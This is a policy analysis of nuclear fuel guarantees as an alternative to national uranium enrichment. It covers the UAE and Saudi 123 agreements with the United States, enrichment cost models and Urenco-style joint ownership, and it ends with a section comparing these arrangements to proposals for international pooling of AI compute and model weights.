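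The arrangement was weaker at the next step, because the contracts sent the enriched uranium to one South Korean company, a KEPCO subsidiary, to be made into fuel assemblies. The best protection against a failure at that company is a stock of finished assemblies at Barakah. The plant's four reactors are each refuelled about every 18 months, so on average one of them needs a reload every four or five months. One spare reload would therefore cover the next reactor due and give the operator another four or five months to find fuel for the one after it.

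The UAE helped to pay for the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan but did not rely on it. The country had renounced enrichment more than two years before the IAEA's Board approved the bank and more than a decade before the first uranium arrived. At Holdren's rate of 20 tonnes a year for 1,000 megawatts, Barakah uses about 110 tonnes of LEU annually, so the bank's entire stock of 90 tonnes would run the plant for only about ten months.

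This is good evidence that a wealthy state with many suppliers can do without its own enrichment. It is weaker evidence that the UAE renounced enrichment because it had a secure fuel supply, since it also wanted American approval for its reactors and had no enrichment plant, trained workforce or public campaign for enrichment to give up.

### Taiwan, Jordan, Vietnam and South Korea

The Obama administration hoped that others would follow the UAE. Taiwan did, in an agreement that entered into force in 2014 and bound it not to enrich or reprocess. It could hardly refuse, because it depended on American weapons and diplomatic support, and the United States had already stopped Taiwan's secret work towards a bomb in the 1970s and 1980s. Its acceptance is therefore better evidence of American leverage than of satisfaction with the fuel market.

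Jordan would not sign on those terms. It had no enrichment plant and no immediate use for one, but it hoped to mine its uranium deposits and wanted to keep the option of enriching the uranium. Its talks with Washington stalled over this, and it lost American nuclear cooperation. It bought a small research reactor from South Korea and negotiated with Russia over power reactors that it later decided not to build.

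In 2014 the United States concluded an agreement with Vietnam, which it wanted as a partner, and accepted a weaker commitment than the gold standard it had set with the UAE a few years earlier. Vietnam stated that it intended to rely on the international market for fuel instead of acquiring sensitive technology, but the statement was political and did not bind later governments.

South Korea had the best economic case of the four for enriching uranium. Its reactors have a combined capacity of about 26,000 megawatts and, by Holdren's figures, need about 3.8 million SWU a year, all of it imported. Its 123 agreement of 2015 with the United States allowed enrichment below 20% if a high-level commission of the two governments agreed. The United States long opposed enrichment under this provision. In November 2025 President Trump reversed that position, and the two governments have since been negotiating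 the scope of an enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association. The programme would not include American technology.

An enrichment plant in South Korea could supply a large fleet of reactors, but it would also bring the country closer to being able to build nuclear weapons. North Korea already has them, and many South Koreans want their own. In a 1992 declaration, both Koreas promised not to possess enrichment or reprocessing plants, but North Korea broke that promise. American consent would therefore remove one of the main remaining barriers to such a plant.

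### The Saudi route to enrichment

American and Saudi officials negotiated for more than a decade because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. In November 2025 the two governments declared the negotiations complete (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Trump approved the text on 16 July 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July. Congress has published it as House Document 119-191.

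The political statements about enrichment contradict one another. Wright said in November 2025 that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though he may have meant only the declaration made that week. NucNet reports that Trump posted the same denial about the agreement in July, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that he gave American consent to enrichment in advance. The wording quoted by the Arms Control Association supports neither account, because it allows uranium covered by the agreement to be enriched only after a joint study and "if the parties agree in writing".

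The steps run as follows:

1. When the agreement enters into force, the two governments begin a two-year study of enrichment and conversion. They examine whether enrichment could be commercially viable in both countries, which technology the United States might develop for use in Saudi Arabia, how the IAEA could inspect it, and what proliferation risks it would bring.
2. They then consult on whether to transfer sensitive technology or a whole plant, and on the approvals each would need at home.
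3. If they agree in writing, a plant using American technology may enrich uranium to 5%.
4. To go above 5%, up to 20%, they must complete another study devoted to that level.

The United States can refuse at each step, but if it agrees to all of them, the plant could produce material that needs little further work to reach weapons grade.

Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The German plan of 2008 had relied on similar secrecy, but its plant would have stood on land under IAEA authority. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that if the study recommended against an American plant, Saudi Arabia could build its own or turn to another supplier after ten years. The published text contains neither arrangement, but they may be in two side letters that the administration gave Congress in confidence.

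### Inspectors at covered sites

Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA is to carry out. The Agency told PBS that it would consider requests to verify bilateral agreements under its usual procedures (*Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*). The IAEA's Board must approve the safeguards agreement before any nuclear cooperation starts.

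Some of the measures go beyond ordinary safeguards. Saudi Arabia must describe every building at the "covered sites" where it cooperates with the United States, report its imports and exports under the agreement, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors can visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and take environmental samples at specific locations.

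| | UAE agreement, 2009 | Saudi agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a joint study and written consent |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Not renounced, but American consent needed for material under the agreement |
| Extra inspection | Additional Protocol | Bilateral safeguards |
| Where it applies | The whole country | Sites of US–Saudi cooperation |

The limit on location matters most. Saudi Arabia could mine and mill uranium by itself without declaring it under the bilateral agreement. If inspectors suspected a secret plant elsewhere, they could not use the agreement to demand access, whereas the Additional Protocol provides for such visits. The two governments would only have to consult the Agency about resolving its question. The arrangement should therefore make it difficult to misuse an American plant unnoticed, but it would do little to reveal centrifuges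 hidden elsewhere, and a state that had learned from operating one plant might well build the next in secret.

### Arguments over the agreement

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the deal as the legal basis for a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars. Supporters also argue that Saudi Arabia will have nuclear power anyway, and that the United States can influence only a programme it takes part in. The Heritage Foundation's *Navigating the Rough Terrain of a U.S.–Saudi Arabia Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement*, written before the final text, argued that refusing an agreement or making it too restrictive would not serve non-proliferation.

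This argument has some merit, because the NPT does not forbid Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium under safeguards, and without an agreement it has no obligation to the United States to exercise restraint. A plant operated by Americans would also leave it less able to build nuclear weapons than one run by its own engineers. The reported ten-year wait, if binding, would also be a new limit.

The warning that Russia or China would sell Saudi Arabia enrichment technology instead is less convincing. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines make the Additional Protocol, or an acceptable substitute, a condition for such sales. Neither has sold Saudi Arabia any enrichment technology, although both cooperate with it. Rosatom earns money by supplying fuel for the reactors it builds, so it has a commercial reason not to help a customer make its own fuel.

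The commercial gains are uncertain too. Saudi Arabia asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but no American ones, to bid for its first two reactors. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to using "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add foreign companies to the list of these suppliers. After the US–India agreement of 2008, which came with similar promises of exports, no American company sold India a reactor. An enrichment and fuel industry in Saudi Arabia would also compete with American fuel suppliers.

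The critics' strongest evidence is a statement by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible", and repeated the point in 2023. Fuel deliveries cannot remove that motive. The economic case for a Saudi enrichment plant is also weak. The two planned reactors would each produce 1,400 megawatts and together need about 410,000 SWU a year, a small fraction of the world's enrichment capacity. A plant large enough to supply them could, by Holdren's figures, produce enough weapons uranium for about 80 implosion bombs a year. Saudi Arabia says it also wants to export fuel, but an IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency survey judged the country's explored uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

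A black box reduces the danger but does not remove it. Saudi regulators would need to know something about the plant to license it, and the joint study itself could reveal technical information. If relations broke down, the Saudi government could seize the plant and its centrifuges, though it might not be able to run them at first.

The agreement also complicates the American position on Iran. The United States was asking Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years while offering Saudi Arabia, Iran's rival, a decision on enrichment after two years.

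### The review in Congress

A 123 agreement that meets all nine legal conditions takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The foreign affairs committees review the agreement for the first 30 days and the full Congress for the other 60. The president can veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress has to approve an agreement only if the president exempts it from one of the conditions, and he has not exempted the Saudi agreement.

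The administration submitted the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. The Arms Control Association takes that date from the documents, and i24NEWS's *The Kingdom strongly supports non-proliferation* reports a letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House on the same day. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, gives 24 July, probably by mistake. Parks's *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress* (2026) reports that Congress was in recess in late August and that the review was to start when it returned, which is why the 90-day review had not ended in November.

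Opposition had once come from both parties. As a senator, Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required the gold standard and the Additional Protocol for Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch, and its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, still wanted gold standard terms. That same month, the White House sent its report justifying the absence of the Protocol.

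House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026), and Markey and Jeff Merkley introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. Markey said the deal was "about megatons and not megawatts" (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). A White House official replied that the deal was for civilian purposes only and would help American industry. On 8 December the senators forced a vote on whether to proceed with their resolution, which needed only a simple majority (AP, *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026), and lost by 50 votes to 49.

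That left the 30-year agreement on course to enter into force later in December, as AGSI had expected. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress could try to attach conditions to exports, as an earlier one did with China. The day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and other Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, but the administration can withhold cooperation until Saudi Arabia joins.

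### What renunciation now costs

Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have a strong argument for invoking its clause. The United States could reply that Saudi Arabia has received only a study, and that the Saudi terms are no better than the UAE's until both governments approve enrichment. The UAE could answer that a route to enrichment is already better than a ban, and that Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the Additional Protocol. It could also ask to see the side letters, since it cannot judge the Saudi terms without them.

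Even so, the UAE may prefer not to enrich uranium. Barakah runs well on imported fuel, and an enrichment plant would be expensive and would reduce the trust the country gained in 2009. The clause could be more useful for bargaining over other American favours.

For states that have yet to sign, the calculation has changed. Let B be the value of American nuclear cooperation to a state, E the value it places on keeping the option to enrich, and p the chance that Washington will cooperate even if it refuses to renounce. A state that renounces gets B. A state that refuses keeps E and expects pB as well, so renouncing is the better choice only if

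E < (1 − p)B.

Suppose, with invented figures, that B is 100 and p is 10%. A state will then renounce enrichment unless it values it at more than 90. If the Saudi example raises p to 60%, that threshold falls to 40. To persuade a state that values enrichment at 60, Washington would then have to offer cooperation worth 150, perhaps by adding reactor finance or security guarantees.

This formula leaves out the delay that refusing the UAE's terms can cause. Saudi Arabia spent more than a decade negotiating and still has no power reactor, while the UAE connected its first to the grid in 2020. A country short of electricity might accept the UAE's terms to avoid that delay. But Saudi Arabia was able to wait, and other states with oil, gas or a valuable alliance could do the same. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that current and future American partners may seek similar agreements.

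The UAE's clause should have made Washington more reluctant to improve on the 2009 terms, since a concession to one neighbour could lead to a second concession. It did not prevent the Saudi agreement, but it gave the UAE some protection against having renounced enrichment too early. The next state asked to renounce enrichment will have good reason to demand a stronger clause, under which its promise lapses if a neighbour receives better terms.

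## Whether guaranteed fuel can replace national enrichment

Supporters of fuel guarantees rely on an argument with three premises:

1. States build enrichment plants mainly because they fear losing their fuel supply.
2. A guarantee would replace whatever a cut-off took away.
3. Governments believe that the guarantor would deliver.

If all three hold, a state with guaranteed fuel has little reason to build an enrichment plant. But a government that felt secure about its supply might still build one for some minor reason if it were cheap.

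Most states with reactors already buy enrichment without a guarantee. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American 123 agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard. She writes that most states have nevertheless concluded that buying enriched uranium is cheaper than making it and arouses less suspicion. A guarantee changes little for these states, so its value depends on the few that would otherwise build an enrichment plant.

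### What governments wanted from their plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) tried to list every enrichment and reprocessing plant that any country began to build between 1939 and 2012. They searched public records on the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

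These data are evidence against the first premise. About 60% of the plants had a military use. Of the 31 countries, 22 built at least one military plant and 21 built at least one in secret. A government worried only about reactor fuel has no need to do either. About 40% of the plants, including some of the military ones, were laboratory facilities, far too small to fuel a power station.

The totals exaggerate the military share of the problem that a fuel bank addresses. The United States and Russia account for nearly 40% of the military plants, the list includes reprocessing plants, and a plant counts as military if the armed forces merely helped to build or run it. On the other hand, Japan's plants count as civilian, although Japan may have wanted them partly to keep a weapons option. Nine countries had only civilian plants, but fear of a fuel cut-off is only one possible motive for building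 them, and the dataset does not measure how much a government feared one.

McKinney's undergraduate thesis at Duke University, *Reactive Latency* (2019), used the same data to test whether states acquire such plants in response to their neighbours. In many of her statistical models, states with a nuclear-armed neighbour were significantly more likely to acquire enrichment or reprocessing. A neighbour with a commercial-scale plant had a similar effect that just missed statistical significance. This suggests that security matters, but neighbours often share wealth, technology and trading partners, and with only 31 countries, these influences are hard to separate.

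Officials' own words are more direct evidence. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) cited a secret 1978 Brazilian document stating that nuclear latency increased the country's bargaining power. Two former Japanese defence ministers spoke of latency's value as a deterrent, and Spanish officials in the 1980s saw it as protection against countries in North Africa. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of the same book, recounts how General Ivan Kukoč openly warned in 1977 that Yugoslavia would build a bomb if anyone attacked it. The country then had a small reprocessing plant outside Belgrade. Such statements show that officials valued latency once they had it or were close to it, but do not prove that they built the plants to get it.

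Researchers disagree about whether latency brings these benefits. Fuhrmann and Tkach examined pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000 and found that a state with latency was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute. Mehta and Whitlark used a different design in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* and found no deterrent effect. Fuhrmann's later work compares how rivals voted at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired a plant. Their positions moved 8–12% closer if that state was not racing for a bomb and 10–32% further apart if it was. UN votes are a loose measure of influence, and a government that shows restraint may be improving its relations in other ways. But believing in the benefits is enough to make a government want a plant, and fuel deliveries would not provide those benefits.

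Brazil had several reasons to enrich uranium. *Economic and Non-Proliferation Policy Considerations of Uranium Enrichment in Brazil and Argentina* (Short, Weimar and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US government, concluded that national and economic security drove both countries' nuclear policies more than cost did. Brazil wanted to be self-sufficient in reactor fuel, to earn more by exporting its uranium enriched instead of raw, and to fuel nuclear-powered submarines. The study assumed that the submarines would need HEU, which Brazil's agreements with other governments barred it from importing. A promise of LEU for power stations would have met only the first of these aims, and might not have met even that, since a country can want self-sufficiency even if it doesn't expect its supply to be cut off. Argentina was more willing to rely on the market for raw uranium, and closed its only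 mine in the 1990s because imports were much cheaper.

### Civil nuclear aid and weapons programmes

A successful guarantee would make reactors easier to run, and some research suggests that civil nuclear help itself encourages weapons programmes. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reviews these studies. Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with more civil nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Kroenig found a similar pattern among states that received enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found one among states that received IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle.

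Miller objects that such measures are too broad to show the effect of power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. He therefore looked at reactors themselves and, for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, asked whether the country started a weapons programme the following year.

| Power reactors in the country | Observations | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
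|---|---|---|
| None in operation | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one in operation | 592 | 0.17% |
| None in operation or being built | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| At least one in operation or being built | 780 | 0.51% |

Countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which may be why the last two rows seem to support the critics of nuclear power. Miller ran nine regressions, most with controls for industry, income or security, and found no statistically significant effect in any. Seven of the estimates were negative. When he controlled for economic and industrial capacity, having a reactor in operation or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

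These percentages come from only 15 weapons programmes, four of which began in countries with a reactor operating or under construction, so one doubtful case can change the result. Iran's half-built reactors stood idle when its weapons programme began, and removing Iran from the simplest model cuts the estimated effect by about a quarter. The study is good evidence against a large effect of reactors on proliferation but cannot exclude a moderate one. It also did not test enrichment plants separately.

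Miller's explanation is more relevant to fuel guarantees. He argues that reactors attract foreign scrutiny and make a country vulnerable to sanctions, because most designs depend on imported fuel. If he is right, the fear of losing fuel supplies, which a guarantee is meant to relieve, also discourages states from seeking weapons. A guarantee that supplied fuel regardless of the customer's conduct would weaken that restraint. The IAEA's schemes avoid this by excluding states with unresolved safeguards disputes, but a government that expects suppliers to use such disputes against it will find the guarantee less reassuring.

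### What a national plant costs

By Holdren's figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs 146,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year. At the average price American reactor operators paid in 2025, $108.70 per SWU (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Uranium Marketing Annual Report*, 2026), that would cost about $15.9 million. *Multinational Approaches To Limiting The Spread Of Sensitive Nuclear Fuel Cycle Capabilities* (LaMontagne, 2005), a report written at Harvard for a US official, put the annual cost for a reactor of this size at $13.7 million. LaMontagne estimated that a $1 billion enrichment plant would cost well over $100 million a year to build and run, so a country would need more than 10,000 megawatts of reactors before a plant made economic sense.

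Short and colleagues give production costs for two possible Brazilian plants. The table compares these costs, increased by half to roughly match US consumer price inflation since 2008, with the cost of buying the same amount at the 2025 average price.

| Plant's yearly output | Production cost, 2008 | Adjusted cost | Making it | Buying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 SWU | $125 per SWU | $188 per SWU | $66 million | $38 million |
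| 1.4 million SWU | $80 per SWU | $120 per SWU | $168 million | $152 million |

If the cost per SWU keeps falling with size at the rate these two estimates imply, a plant could produce enrichment as cheaply as the market sells it at about 1.9 million SWU a year, enough for 13 large reactors. South Korea, with about 26,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, is well above that threshold, and Saudi Arabia, with two planned reactors, is far below it. The threshold depends heavily on the market price, and at $150 per SWU it falls to five reactors. A buyer signing a contract now might well pay more than the 2025 average, which includes deliveries under older contracts. But a country new to centrifuges would probably have higher costs than an experienced operator.

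An uneconomic plant can still be worth having as insurance. The smaller plant costs $28 million a year more than buying, and its output would fuel 2,400 megawatts of reactors. If a supply cut-off idled those reactors for a year and replacement electricity cost an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an illustrative figure, the country would lose about $950 million. The plant would therefore be worth its extra cost if the chance of such a cut-off exceeded 3% a year.

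Let q be the yearly chance of a cut-off, L the loss it would cause, C the extra cost of a national plant, and M the yearly value the government places on everything else the plant offers, from prestige to a weapons option. The government builds if

qL + M > C.

A guarantee that would work with probability g reduces the expected loss, so the government then builds only if

(1 − g)qL + M > C.

Suppose the government puts q at 5% and has no other motive to build an enrichment plant. Its expected loss is then about $47 million a year, so it builds the plant. If it is offered a guarantee that it expects to work four times out of five, the expected loss falls to $9.5 million and the government no longer builds. But if the plant's other benefits are worth even $20 million a year to the government, it builds with or without the guarantee.

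A domestic fuel reserve would be cheaper than either plant in the table. At 2025 American prices, the uranium and enrichment in a year's fuel for 2,400 megawatts would cost about $120 million. Holding it would cost about $6 million a year at 5% interest, or somewhat more with conversion and fabrication included. Keeping the reserve as finished assemblies at the power station would also protect the country if a fabricator refused to supply it. A national enrichment plant would be better in a cut-off lasting many years, but only if the country also had uranium and a fuel factory.

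### Whether the fuel would arrive

The banks at Angarsk and in Kazakhstan supply uranium hexafluoride, which must still be fabricated into fuel, so they cannot by themselves guarantee that a reactor will be supplied. Szegedi (2026) argues in *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks* that supply security depends on conversion, fabrication and the licensing of fuel for particular reactors as well as on uranium and enrichment. National enrichment does not solve this problem either, because a state that enriched its own uranium but bought its fuel assemblies abroad could still be refused them.

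The third premise depends on the guarantor's politics. LaMontagne interviewed officials in possible supplier states and found almost universal interest in a joint guarantee, but most doubted that governments had the will to agree on its terms. He proposed a reserve that would release fuel when a supplier failed to deliver, unless the supplier had stopped because it suspected the customer of proliferation. Yet Canada's embargo of 1977 and the American refusals to supply Tarapur arose from non-proliferation policy, so this exception would leave buyers exposed to much of the risk they worry about. Looking for a more sympathetic seller may not help, since Miller found that 11 of the 12 countries making fuel for light-water reactors in 2017 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

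A fuel reserve would reassure buyers more if an independent official, rather than the suppliers, decided when to release the fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) published an argument that a non-political reserve under the IAEA would reduce the need for national enrichment. The Agency's present rules partly provide for this by leaving each release to the Director General. But the Director General has never had to decide a case against the wishes of a powerful member, so governments have no record from which to judge how independent such a decision would be.

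Most buyers still rely mainly on the market for assurance of supply. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says a country with reactors does not need to enrich because fuel is readily available. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that market less dependable. The price-reporting company UxC, in its *Enrichment Market Outlook*, expects the decision of many utilities to move away from Russian supplies to shape the market more fundamentally than any other event.

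The move away from Russian enrichment has been slow. Russia has about 40% of world enrichment capacity, and its share of American enrichment purchases rose from about 20% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Waivers from the US import ban allow some deliveries until the end of 2027. American plants supplied 23% of purchases in 2025, and the average price rose by 11%.

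Western companies are adding enrichment capacity. In 2023 Orano decided to expand its French plant by about 2.5 million SWU a year, with the first output due in 2028, and Urenco decided to add about 700,000 in New Mexico and 750,000 in the Netherlands. Together they slightly exceed the 3.4 million SWU that American utilities bought from Russia in 2025. But European utilities also want to replace Russian enrichment, and supply could be tight if the waivers end before the new French cascades are running.

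A school of international studies in Singapore reports that the American ban has led countries outside the dispute to consider their own enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks (RSIS 2026). These countries worry that Western buyers will compete with them for the remaining supply. The danger is closer to the American shortage of 1974 than to Tarapur, because no one has threatened to cut them off. The Kazakhstan bank is too small to help more than a few of them. But a national plant would take years to build and might open only after new Western capacity had brought prices down. Countries willing to buy from Russia may get better terms, because Russia will need customers for the enrichment it can no longer sell to the United States.

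### Offers as a test of motive

LaMontagne doubted that fuel offers would deter a government determined to enrich, but he thought they could expose its motives. If a state could buy fuel cheaply and securely and still insisted on its own plant, it could no longer justify the plant on economic grounds. Other governments would then find it easier to agree on diplomatic pressure, sanctions or force.

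The cost figures support part of this. A country that builds a small plant when a year's reserve of fuel would cost much less is either preparing for a very long cut-off or wants something besides fuel. That need not be a bomb, since LaMontagne's own list of hidden motives includes naval propulsion, commercial gain, energy independence and national pride. Short and colleagues doubted that Brazil or Argentina would accept a fuel supply arrangement, because both so strongly wanted self-sufficiency, but they did not think either government was seeking weapons and saw no need for immediate American action against either programme.

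A state may also refuse an offer of fuel to express a view about rights, as several of the states that opposed the Angarsk reserve did in 2009, or because it distrusts the supplier, as Iran may have done. LaMontagne recognised the problem of rights and advised suppliers to respect those under Article IV while reducing the incentive to exercise them. His proposal to treat refusal as a warning sign makes this harder, because a government that knows others will use a refusal to justify sanctions has reason to suspect the offer.

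A fuel offer reveals most about a government's intentions if a peaceful government would give up little by accepting it and a government that wants a weapons option would give up a great deal. Requiring customers to give up enrichment does demand a large sacrifice from the second government, but it also repels peaceful ones that care about their rights. The Angarsk and Kazakhstan reserves don't have this requirement, so both kinds of government can accept, and their answers reveal nothing about their intentions. A temporary commitment might work better. LaMontagne suggested that customers forgo enrichment and reprocessing for ten years at a time, which would let a peaceful government accept without permanently giving up its legal position. A government that wanted a bomb could also accept and wait, but it would lose ten years of practice with centrifuges.

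### Jointly owned plants

A share in an enrichment plant can satisfy motives for national enrichment that a fuel guarantee does not. An owner receives profits as well as uranium, and has a say in whether the plant sells to a particular customer. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have run such a business together, Urenco, since the 1970s. Germany and the Netherlands host Urenco enrichment plants without having nuclear weapons, and neither needs a wholly national plant.

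It is hard to know how widely this success could be repeated. Only 20 of the 241 plants that Fuhrmann and Tkach list had owners from more than one country, and 16 of those were in Europe or belonged to Urenco. Urenco's owners were already allies with large electricity industries, and Germany was under American protection. Rivals would have more reason to fear that a partner would copy the technology or seize the plant. A. Q. Khan stole Urenco's designs even though its owners were allies.

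Brazil and Argentina were a harder test, since both had run weapons-related programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. In February 2008 they agreed to set up a commission whose tasks included working towards a joint enrichment company. Short and colleagues thought pooling made economic sense because Argentina needed less than 150,000 SWU a year. A plant sized to supply that plus Brazil's 350,000 would still have been small. By the scaling used above, it would produce at about $167 per SWU in today's money, over 50% more than the 2025 market average. Short and colleagues calculated that the company would need export orders for another 500,000 to 1 million SWU a year to compete.

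They also suggested offering both countries a share in an American plant, without access to its technology, in return for a promise not to compete with it. This would resemble Iran's stake in Eurodif, including the risk that the host might withhold the product. The choice of site and the degree of access to the technology determine which motives a joint plant can satisfy:

| Motive | Fuel guarantee | Share in a plant abroad | Joint plant at home |
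|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a cut-off | Relieved if the state trusts the guarantor | Relieved if it trusts the host | Largely relieved for enrichment |
| Commerce | Not met | Dividends | Profits and jobs |
| Prestige and skills | Not met | Hardly met | Partly met, more so if local staff run the centrifuges |
| Weapons option | Not met | Not met | Partly met, because the state could seize the plant |

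A joint plant at home, the arrangement most likely to satisfy a state that wants its own plant, therefore also leaves that state with the greatest latent ability to make nuclear weapons. For a state without centrifuges, a share in a plant abroad is the safer offer, and a stock of finished fuel at home would cover much of the risk that the host might stop deliveries. A joint plant at home makes more sense where the government already has a national plant and will not close it, since foreign partners on site would make the plant harder to misuse without giving the state a capability it lacked.

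## Proposals to pool AI compute or hold model weights internationally, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several writers have proposed a bargain for artificial intelligence (AI) like the one governments tried with reactor fuel. A state would get access to advanced AI through a shared institution and accept limits on developing it alone. The institution could share compute (the computing power of specialised chips in data centres) or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares a central AI training project to an enrichment plant, and the trained weights to the LEU that the plant ships to power stations.

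Under most of these proposals, the institution would hold chips or weights, or decide which states may buy chips. None would commit it to replacing compute that a supplier withholds for political reasons, as the bank in Kazakhstan is meant to do for enriched uranium. Several rely on the threat of withholding compute to make members follow the rules.

### Chips in return for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate the most advanced ("frontier") AI at home to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members, and deny advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk weights to non-member states. Companies would still own the chips. A central organisation would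 publish standards and check whether members applied them, and members that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

In return for regulating its AI industry, a poorer member could choose subsidised use of existing models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for its experts, or cash. O'Keefe does not set the amounts, which recipients would help negotiate, so for now the offer is as open-ended as the "fullest possible exchange" in Article IV of the NPT. He also warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the compute and weights it had received.

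Belfield's proposal has a clearer test for access. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards and monitor AI companies and data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, chip-producing states would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. He says large buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent this, and critics would call it as unequal as the NPT.

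A state cut off under this agreement would keep its chips, but Belfield thinks stockpiling would not help much because newer chips would soon outclass them. He also discusses chips that need regular signed permission to keep working. Suppliers could slow or stop these chips after delivery, but no uranium supplier can do this to fuel inside a reactor. A buyer of such chips would therefore depend on its suppliers more than a buyer of reactor fuel does.

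In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes leaving model weights free to download and putting the controls in the chips. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that many poorer countries cannot train frontier models and so need open ones. Chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered copies, and report regularly to a licensing body. A state that kept breaking the rules would lose its certification and eventually its access to "governed compute pools". To limit abuse, Gomes would require several parties to authorise any shutdown and have regional bodies, perhaps under the African Union or Mercosur, do the checking.

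The US government briefly adopted a conditional scheme. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 as dividing the world into three groups for the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights, with almost no restrictions on close allies. According to Gomes, the rule also capped the computing power that companies could install in some countries and let approved data centres buy chips more easily. It was a supplier's licensing system in which other governments had no vote, and it did not guarantee anyone a supply. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

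CNAS, a Washington think tank, came closest to the reasoning behind fuel guarantees (CNAS 2025). It advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". But it also wanted safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. A buyer who read both recommendations could suspect, as opponents of the Angarsk reserve did, that the supplier wanted to keep its advantage.

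### One developer for many states

In the most ambitious designs, the institution trains the models itself. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a secure facility that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require cloud companies to block larger runs. The consortium would hold the chips and the weights, much as the authority proposed in 1946 would have held all the world's enrichment plants.

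Members would give up independent development above the threshold and receive a share of the results, beginning with scientific advances such as new medicines. If the consortium later judged its general-purpose systems safe, members would also share the income from those. However, Hausenloy and colleagues expect security to limit who can work inside the consortium, so a state might give up its own programme without its scientists getting access to the shared one. In a footnote, they suggest a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while the consortium monitored their use.

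*Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a worldwide cap on compute, so that the consortium's researchers would not have to race anyone. Neither plan fits easily with the models developers have since released. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. According to an estimate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, uses in a draft treaty, training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times MAGIC's limit.

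Belfield's alternative has fewer members. The United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would jointly pay for a series of training clusters in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. China would be excluded because of the risk of espionage. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to it, while older chips would go to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries.

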